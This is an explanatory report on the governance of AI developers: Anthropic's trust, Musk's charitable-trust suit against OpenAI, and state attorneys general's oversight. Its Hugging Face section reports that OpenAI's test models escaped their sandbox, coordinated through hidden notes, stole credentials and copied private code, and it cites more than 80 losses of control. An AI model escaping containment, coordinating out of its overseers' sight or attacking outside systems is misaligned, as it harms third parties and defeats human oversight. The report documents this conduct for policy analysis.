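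Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's chair, is the only one of its five original trustees still serving. He runs a global health organization. The other trustees are now Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed to go public. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists that among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

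Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) argues that Fontaine's place on the trust gives the security establishment a say in how the company is governed. One trustee's background is weak evidence of capture, and national security expertise is useful to a company that must protect its models from theft. But the example shows how a government could gain influence over a leading developer without changing its charter or buying shares.

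Investors worry more that such guardians could cost them money, a problem that Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk". The name comes from the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000 under an agreement that created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board's members largely choose their own successors. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states responded by selling their investments in Unilever, so Unilever's shareholders bore part of the cost of a decision that its directors had not made.

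Unilever then got around the independent board. In June 2022 it sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, which could keep selling there. The board sued, but in August a federal judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December but were back in court by late 2024, when the board accused Unilever of suppressing its statements about Gaza. The dispute supports the investors' complaint that mission guardians can be expensive. But it also suggests that an owner who controls the assets can often get its way without removing the guardians.

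With AI, a mistaken veto could cost investors far more than a boycott of ice cream, and a mistaken override could put the public at risk. An override clause is safest when the people who can use it have no financial reason to do so. Anthropic's founders do have a financial reason, since each one's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, or $4 billion after the pledged donations. Employees often own stock too, though they may know more about a model's dangers than anyone outside the company.

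Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. The Class F share has since closed off the most direct route to such a veto, because public shareholders can't win a general vote when the founders vote together.

### How a decisive advantage would change veto-holders' incentives

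Public investors are the least likely to resist. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, and the offering went ahead with that control in place. Shareholders who expect enormous returns have reason to accept a loss of votes. A decisive lead would increase the expected returns, so shareholders would have more to lose by objecting.

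Employees had their greatest influence in 2023 because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI systems did most of the research, a mass resignation would slow the company much less. Automation would not take away a formal vote, like the one that comes with Class E shares, but management decides whom to hire and fire. If a company needed only a few hundred people, the voters could end up being its most loyal staff.

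As the leading company grew more powerful, the founders who control it would gain more from removing a trust. Some might still want to keep it because they believe in the mission or distrust one another. The deadlock rule gives them another reason to stay united, since a split would pass their deciding vote to the Class A shareholders.

The OpenAI Foundation's financial interest would grow with the company. Its 26% stake was worth about $220 billion at the June 2026 valuation. If the valuation rose tenfold, the stake would be worth $2.2 trillion, not counting any additional shares. The Foundation's directors could sincerely believe that this money would do more good than a delay. The larger the company's lead, the more charitable funding they would have to give up to use their veto.

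Anthropic's trustees own no stake that would tempt them in this way, but they would face a harder decision. If the company were only slightly ahead of a more reckless rival, its executives could argue that removing the directors would let the rival take the lead. That argument would be much weaker if the company had a wide lead, because it could pause without being overtaken. But by then the executives might no longer need investors, most of their staff or outside suppliers. If they refused to recognize the trust's new directors, the trustees would have to rely on a court order.

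## Charitable-trust duties and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Charitable-trust duties are harder to remove than a public benefit corporation's mission. The corporation's directors and shareholders can agree to drop its mission, but a charity's directors can't free its property from its charitable purpose by vote alone. The duties matter for OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, but not for Anthropic, which has never been a charity. Elon Musk's lawsuit gave a court the chance to decide what these duties require of a leading AI developer, but the case ended without resolving that question.

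### How property becomes tied to a purpose

In California, a charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and a donor (the "settlor") who shows an intention to create the trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set out this test in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under the rules she applied, someone who gives a university $10 million creates a trust if the gift is for medical research, but not if it is for the university's general purposes.

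A nonprofit corporation's founding documents can also bind it. The California Supreme Court held in *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953) that a corporation organized solely for charity holds all its assets in trust for the purposes in its articles. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, holds the directors of such a corporation to the standards of corporate law rather than the stricter standards for trustees, but they must still pursue the charity's purpose.

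People who hold charitable property must keep to its purpose and may not hand it to insiders. They may sell it, pay market salaries or invest in a business if that serves the purpose, but a fair price alone does not always justify a deal. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity had leased out its hospital and planned to spend the rent on medical clinics. A California appeals court ruled that it had to go on running a hospital because it held the property for that purpose.

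If a charitable trust's purpose becomes illegal, impossible or impracticable, a court can redirect the property to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy pres, from the French for "as near as possible". After the Civil War, a Massachusetts court redirected a fund for ending slavery to the support of former slaves. Courts are much less willing to redirect property merely because it could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil stock worth around $10 million for charity in Marin County, a wealthy area near San Francisco. The stock grew to be worth hundreds of millions, and the trustee asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but a California court refused in 1986.

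By the same reasoning, an AI charity whose assets had become immensely valuable couldn't abandon its mission just because the proceeds would fund better causes. It would have to convince a judge that the mission had become impracticable, and the judge would then approve the nearest substitute. OpenAI's lawyers instead argued in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, that OpenAI's purpose was the same and only its structure was changing.

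### Who can enforce the purpose

Members of the public usually can't sue to enforce a charitable trust, even though it exists for their benefit. If every beneficiary could sue, OpenAI would have billions of potential plaintiffs, and defending against even a few of them could use up a charity's money. Enforcement belongs mainly to the state attorney general, and until 1964 nobody else in California could do it.

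In 1964, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, the California Supreme Court let outvoted trustees challenge the majority's plan to change the kind of medicine their college taught. The court saw practical problems in relying on the attorney general alone. It was less worried about harassing lawsuits from trustees, who are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. A director of OpenAI's nonprofit could probably sue on the same basis, but one who resigned in protest could lose that right. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed a self-dealing claim by Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, because both had left the organization (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

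People with a special interest in a trust can also sue, such as a resident of a charitable home that is about to close.

Donors are the most contested exception. The 1959 edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, said donors could not sue as donors, but the current edition says they can. California courts had already moved toward allowing such suits. In 2005, an appeals court let a donor sue UCLA's fundraising foundation over a claim that the university had failed to fill a professorship in heart and chest surgery with a qualified person.

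### From the first complaint to the trial

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, but withdrew the case the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it (OpenAI 2025, motion for summary judgment). In August 2024 he sued again in federal court, naming OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president. He later added Microsoft as a defendant and expanded the complaint to 26 claims, ranging from breach of contract to racketeering.

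Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's conversion until the trial. At a hearing in February 2025, she criticized his filings as vague and broad but said that "something is going to trial", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). She refused the injunction a month later. Musk had no gift agreement and relied on emails and social media posts. In a September 2017 exchange, he told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. But other evidence suggested Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. The judge called his chance of success "a toss-up", which was too low for an order that would have given him much of what he wanted before a trial.

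The rest of the ruling was better for Musk. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would serve the public interest, and that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion would cause irreparable harm. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took her to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that the existence of a trust was debatable. The judge offered to try the core claims in the fall of 2025, because the full case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial began on April 27, 2026, six months after OpenAI completed its conversion.

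By then Musk's case was much narrower. Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed about half of the claims and postponed others, including the antitrust claims, to a second phase. Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). The jury heard claims for breach of charitable trust, for unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else), and against Microsoft for knowingly helping with the breach.

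Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept evidence about AI safety out of the trial. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), she said a court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

### Why Musk lost

The nine jurors advised Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the final decision. On May 18, after a three-week trial, they deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

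Musk had three years to sue for breach of trust, counted from when he knew or should have known about it. Since he filed in August 2024, he needed to show that he neither knew nor should have known before August 2021. OpenAI pointed to much earlier dates. Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of its public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

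Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change. Altman had told him that the subsidiary's investors "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had also told him the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Musk said he understood the breach only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in early 2023.

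Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Appeals there often take more than a year, so the case was probably still unresolved in December 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested the appeal might be difficult. When Musk should have known about the breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings. If he won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial.

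### What the verdict left undecided

The court decided only that Musk's own claims were filed too late. It did not decide whether his donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that Musk had standing as a donor, but the final judgment doesn't depend on that ruling, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

Musk's best evidence of a trust was what OpenAI said about itself while raising money. Its certificate of incorporation said that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that it would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had made a general gift with no written conditions, and that OpenAI's tax filings reported no restricted donations. One of them, Sarah Eddy, told the jury that the money came with no strings attached, according to Michigan Public's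 *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's argument seems stronger on nonprofit status than on open source, because "when applicable" gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. Even if Musk created no trust of his own, the *Pacific Home* rule might still bind OpenAI's assets to its stated mission. An attorney general could enforce that duty, though a donor might not be able to.

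To prove breach, Musk's lawyers argued that the nonprofit had become a shell. They said it had transferred its staff and technology, and that the profit cap was so high that investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received the excess. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, compared the for-profit to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Brockman's stake in the company had grown to about $30 billion. In private notes from 2017, he had written that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

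OpenAI replied that the nonprofit had received a fair price for its assets, based on an independent valuation, and had kept control of the subsidiary. The nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion by the time of the trial. Donations had brought in only about $133 million between 2016 and 2020, while Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. OpenAI told the attorney general in a letter that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, its model from two years earlier.

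The *Queen of Angels* case weakens the fair-price argument, because the hospital charity in that case was also being paid. But that charity had stopped running its hospital, while OpenAI's nonprofit could still direct the subsidiary's work. A court would therefore have to judge how much control the nonprofit actually had. Musk could cite the employee revolt that reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023, and OpenAI could cite the nonprofit's legal power to replace the company's directors.

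OpenAI also disputed Musk's right to sue as a donor. Musk had given through donor-advised funds and through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that collected money for OpenAI before it had its own tax exemption. A donor to a donor-advised fund gets an immediate tax deduction but gives up ownership of the money and can only recommend where it goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up any legal interest in the money, and that no court had ever let such a donor sue the charity that eventually received it. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, reasoning that the funds had followed Musk's recommendations and that barring such suits would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce. Musk also argued that a California statute allowed donors to sue if a charity had solicited them. The two sides were still filing briefs on that point during the trial, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial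 briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026).

Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) reported that Molo told jurors a win for OpenAI would let anyone take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was using the case to hurt a competitor. Both concerns are legitimate. A wealthy donor can afford a lawsuit that an attorney general might avoid, but may also have commercial reasons for wanting a charity to fail.

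### What a court could have ordered

Musk asked the court to award the defendants' gains to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and dismantle the for-profit company. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times the amount donated. Wazzan had been testifying to the judge for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had reached a verdict.

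A transfer of shares would have been the most practical remedy. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, $134 billion was about 16% of the company. Microsoft held more than that, so if the court had found Microsoft liable, it could have ordered a transfer of Microsoft's stock. The nonprofit's stake would have risen from about a quarter to about two-fifths, and no engineer would have had to change jobs. But the transfer would not have changed who controls the company, because the nonprofit already appoints all its directors.

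A buyer who pays a fair price for trust property without knowing of a breach can usually keep it, so Microsoft's knowledge mattered. In 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an internal email that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's donors had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Many employees and other investors would have had a stronger case that they acted in good faith, though anyone who invested after February 2024 could have read about Musk's allegations in the news.

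Dismantling the company would have been much harder. The court could have ordered it to return the technology the nonprofit transferred in 2019, but by 2026 that was worth very little. The valuable models came later and depended on investors' money and Microsoft's computers. A judge can't force researchers to work for a nonprofit, and OpenAI had already spent much of the money that investors might have demanded back. Breaking up the company could also have wiped out much of the nonprofit's $200 billion stake, so winning the case on the charity's behalf might have hurt it. Courts hesitate to undo completed deals when outsiders have relied on them and nobody can restore the original position.

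### Suing early and suing late

If Musk had sued in March 2019, when OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, a court could have reversed the change fairly easily, because Microsoft did not invest until that July. But Musk would have struggled to show harm. The nonprofit was in control, investors' returns were capped, and OpenAI could have said that it had merely found a way to pay for computers. If the three-year limit for suing ran from that announcement, it expired in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT showed how valuable the subsidiary might become.

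Courts also tend to get evidence late. Musk obtained Brockman's notes through discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents after a lawsuit is filed. He didn't have them when Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025, and OpenAI had converted by the time he could show them to a jury.

A donor can avoid some of these problems by putting the conditions and a right to inspect the charity's records in a written gift agreement. The donor and the charity can also sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline for suing while they see how a change works out. Both agreements require the charity's consent, which is easiest to get when it still needs the donor's money.

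Musk's federal case took more than 20 months to reach trial, which could be too long if an AI developer were pulling decisively ahead. A preliminary injunction could come sooner, but the plaintiff would have to ask for it before seeing most of the defendant's documents. An attorney general is in a better position because they can demand a charity's records before suing and, in California, have ten years to sue over charitable property.

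## Attorneys general as overseers of OpenAI

Two state attorneys general supervise OpenAI's nonprofit: Rob Bonta in California, where it operates, and Kathy Jennings in Delaware, which chartered it. In 2025 they set conditions on OpenAI's conversion. Both have investigated OpenAI since its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and Bonta has sued OpenAI.

### Powers over charities

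An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer. American states adopted from English law the idea that this official should protect charities, which have no shareholders to notice when money goes missing and whose beneficiaries may not know they are beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents them. She can therefore bring a case that the beneficiaries themselves have no standing to bring.

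California's charity supervision law gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The law also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, including OpenAI's nonprofit. Bonta's authority over the nonprofit's internal governance is less clear, because courts usually apply the law of the chartering state to a corporation's internal affairs. Critics who petitioned Bonta in 2025 argued that this rule did not apply to OpenAI. In its reply, OpenAI (2025) called the rule's inapplicability "purported".

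These powers apply only where a charity is involved. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to benefit humanity, but only OpenAI is controlled by a charity. An attorney general who thought Anthropic had betrayed its mission would have to rely on laws that apply to any business, such as those against deceiving customers.

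### How the states got their conditions

Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business became news. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to study the deal. After both attorneys general pressed OpenAI, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. They also used the review to raise other complaints. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* describes a letter to OpenAI in which they raised "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers.

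Either attorney general could have sued to stop the conversion, though neither could simply forbid it. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could reduce its commitment to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not convert by the end of 2025, and a lawsuit could easily have lasted past that deadline. The attorneys general therefore had the most influence when OpenAI needed both outside money and a quick, clean approval. A company rich enough to pay for its own computers would have had less reason to bargain.

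### What the restructuring agreements provide

The review ended in October 2025 with a memorandum of understanding in California and a statement of no objection in Delaware, which have nearly the same terms. The California memorandum is a contract between the Attorney General and the nonprofit alone. The for-profit company, OpenAI Group, is not a party, so only the nonprofit, which controls the company, makes the memorandum's promises about it.

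The strongest provisions concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The company must sign a contract that gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but receives everything that board receives. The company must also provide, free of charge, the staff, technology and research access that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any dispute about what is reasonable. On paper, the committee could have a team of engineers to check the company's safety claims.

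The attorneys general themselves received only rights to information, as the table shows.

| Power | Who holds it | Can the holder stop OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or halt company actions on safety and security | The SSC | Yes |
| Consent to changes in the mission, in control or in key voting rights | The Foundation's board | Yes |
| Receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to such changes (in California, also before a headquarters leaves the state) | The attorneys general | No |
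| Meet company executives quarterly and nonprofit directors twice a year | The attorneys general | No |
| Hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review changes that require notice | The attorneys general | No |
| Read a report at least once a year on progress toward the mission | The public | No |

If the Foundation's board decided to sell control of OpenAI to a rival, it would have to send Bonta all the material facts, and the 21-day notice period would not begin until it had done so. Bonta could then hire bankers at the Foundation's expense. If he thought the sale was a mistake, he would still have to find a legal ground for stopping it and persuade a judge to act before the period ended. A stock market listing might not require notice, because the requirement covers a listing only if it changes control or weakens the Foundation's special shares.

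### What happens after a breach

The California agreement has no clause on breach. It sets no fines and no deadline for fixing a violation, and it doesn't reverse the conversion if OpenAI fails to keep its promises. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the nonprofit has consented to that court's jurisdiction. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that only a Delaware court may hear the case.

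Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to order OpenAI to do what it had promised. That would work well for a missing report or an unfilled board seat, because a judge can easily tell whether OpenAI has complied. It would be much harder to prove that directors had secretly considered profits in a safety decision, which the charter's mission-only clause forbids. Damages would do little for either kind of breach, since the state has no obvious financial loss.

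The agreement is also weaker than a consent decree, which is a settlement that a judge adopts as a court order. A company that violates a consent decree immediately risks contempt. If OpenAI violated the California agreement, Bonta would first have to sue and win an order, and OpenAI would risk contempt only if it then disobeyed that order.

False information could have more serious consequences. Bonta promised not to object to the conversion on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that his promise no longer held and challenge the conversion under charity law. But by then a judge would face the same difficulty as in Musk's case, because investors had put in billions of dollars on the assumption that the conversion was final.

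The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI can't end it alone. But a future attorney general who was friendlier to the company could consent, and the text doesn't require a judge's approval or a public hearing.

### The first year of compliance

The best evidence that the SSC has real power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that on other occasions its requests for more data had held up a release. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not revealed when or why the committee used its authority. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for an extra week of tests that management was happy to run.

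The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though its committee can halt the company's releases.

The agreements also required that, within a year, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 the nonprofit added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also joined the company's board. As of early September, Not For Private Gain still listed the requirement as unmet. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, calls this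 the bare minimum. The appointment met the requirement as written, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to win a vote.

Some of the nine also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez runs the bank Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, which are OpenAI customers, and Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent, but they let the board itself decide which directors qualify. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, about two months after the agreements OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares.

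OpenAI's first public report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026, if the year is counted from the conversion. The company had not published one by early September, and it is unclear whether one has appeared since. A late report would be a small breach, but the reporting requirement is the only provision that gives the public a regular account of how the nonprofit uses its powers.

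Some critics want Bonta to reopen the deal before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The Economic Security Project describes a letter in which a coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to check whether its board is independent enough. As in 2025, OpenAI will need investors to believe that it has no serious legal problems before it sells shares.

### The Hugging Face incident

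In May 2026, models that OpenAI was training found a way onto the internet from a test environment that should have been closed. Agents working on separate tasks began leaving one another notes on an improvised message board. OpenAI's staff noticed this but did not understand what it meant, and they continued testing after further warning signs in June and July. Eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which they stole internal credentials and copied private code.

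The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the break-in and reported it to the police. OpenAI had not been running its software for monitoring its models' reasoning on these tests. After the incident became public, OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

State officials responded with subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued one in August that covered the Foundation and its board members as well as the business. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced another around the start of October. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November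 2 that Delaware had followed, a year after Jennings had approved the conversion. If a company responds to a subpoena slowly or incompletely, the state has to ask a judge to compel it.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets officials stop conduct that endangers the community. The caption cites no charity statute, and the opening paragraphs don't mention a charitable trust or the restructuring agreements.

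Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had strict controls. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of thwarting his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims yet.

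OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A spokesman said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta did enter other organizations' systems during tests. That supports OpenAI's complaint of unfairness, but it would not excuse the company if its own testing broke the law.

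Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and to give up profits from the risky practices. Ordinary penalties would hardly matter to a company this size. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the attack as a violation, the total would be $42.5 million, about 0.005% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026. An order to isolate tests and monitor them properly could restrain the company much more.

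A state can also get a preliminary injunction more easily than most plaintiffs. When a statute authorizes an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption, but private plaintiffs like Musk never get it. As of The News International's late-November report, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the latest known court step was the filing.

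Bonta had practical reasons to leave charity law out. Under the two general laws, he doesn't have to prove that a trust exists or what OpenAI's directors were thinking. Both laws apply directly to the for-profit company, as they would to Anthropic, Google or Meta. He can still bring a charity case, because the California agreement reserves his rights in other litigation. But if his account of the subpoenas is right, a year of scheduled meetings under that agreement did not give him the information he needed when something went wrong.

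Penalties against the Foundation would also reduce the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect. Even a payment by the company alone would indirectly cost the Foundation money, since it owns about a quarter of the company.

Other states have investigated or sued OpenAI without any special power over its nonprofit. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, their data and children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Boone counted at least eight states that were already suing over harm from ChatGPT when Bonta filed his case. A company that won over one attorney general would still have to deal with the others.

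### The Hershey sale

An attorney general can use their powers over a charity to stop a very large deal. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune to a trust that runs a school for poor children. In 2002 the trust controlled about 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and in July the trustees' wish to sell the company became public. Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, asked a county court to intervene, and in early September a judge issued a preliminary injunction against the sale. The trustees abandoned the sale two weeks later.

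Fisher stopped the sale about six weeks after the news broke, roughly twice the notice period in the OpenAI agreements. He argued mainly that a sale could devastate the town of Hershey, which depended on the company for jobs. He probably did not help the schoolchildren, since the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million.

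The case shows that a court can quickly override trustees who have the legal power to sell. But the judge only had to tell them not to sign a contract, whereas an order to test AI models safely would need technical standards and continuing supervision. Politics also favored intervention in Pennsylvania, because Fisher was running for governor and the sale was deeply unpopular in Hershey.

### Staff, elections and economic interests

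The complaint against OpenAI lists Bonta and eight other lawyers. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, so it can hire many more, and it already employs many of the people who understand its models best. The California agreement only partly corrects this imbalance. The Foundation must pay for outside experts to review the changes that require 21 days' notice, but not for experts to investigate a dangerous test or a model's behavior. The state would have to pay for those experts itself and compete with AI companies to hire them.

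Voters in California and Delaware choose their attorney general every four years. Elections can encourage an official to take on an unpopular company, as Fisher did, but they also give companies a way to influence who holds the office. Brockman was a founding donor to Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Voters may also reward a dramatic lawsuit more than years of careful meetings about board procedure.

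The agreement reflects California's economic interest in OpenAI. Its preamble credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and mentions the prospect of more tax revenue. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside its commitments on safety and charitable assets. Concern for local jobs pushed Pennsylvania's attorney general to act, but it could discourage California's from acting, because OpenAI may move its headquarters on 21 days' notice if its directors decide that their duties require it.

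That threat has limits, because OpenAI would still be subject to California's consumer law if it sold ChatGPT there, and to the charity supervision law while its nonprofit did business or held assets in the state. The promised jobs also did not stop Bonta from suing a year later. The state's economic interest might have more effect on the settlement terms he would accept.

Pressure from Washington is harder for a state to resist. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force would have difficulty challenging Bonta's lawsuit, because it relies on nuisance and unfair competition laws that apply to every business and are much older than the AI industry. But Congress could pass a statute overriding those laws for AI developers, and California's courts would have to follow it.

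The federal government could also gain a financial reason to protect OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the government a 5% stake. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. Federal regulators are not currently on OpenAI's side, and the Federal Trade Commission began its own investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. If that changed, the federal government could override the law that a state attorney general's case against a leading AI developer depended on, even if the case was strong.

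## Whether public pledges can be enforced

AI companies have also made promises that appear in no corporate charter, trust or settlement. In 2018, for example, OpenAI published a promise to help a safety-minded rival instead of competing with it. A court will enforce such a pledge only if it meets the requirements of contract law, or if another law forbids the company from breaking it or misleading people about it.

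### When a promise becomes a contract

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is something each side gives or promises in exchange. A company that merely announces it will give away half its profits has made no contract, because nobody gave or promised it anything in return.

A public announcement can be an offer if it asks people to do something specific. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its product as directed and caught influenza anyway. Louisa Carlill did both, and in 1892 the English Court of Appeal made the company pay. A judge could easily tell what the company had promised and whether Carlill had earned the reward. Courts refuse to enforce promises too vague to be judged this way, and a promise that a company may drop whenever it likes usually doesn't count as consideration.

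People outside a contract can sometimes enforce it as third-party beneficiaries, if the parties intended to benefit them. This is harder when one party is a government. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), several companies had taken federal money to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles but allegedly failed to do so. The California Supreme Court held that the residents couldn't sue, because the government had made the contracts for a broader public purpose.

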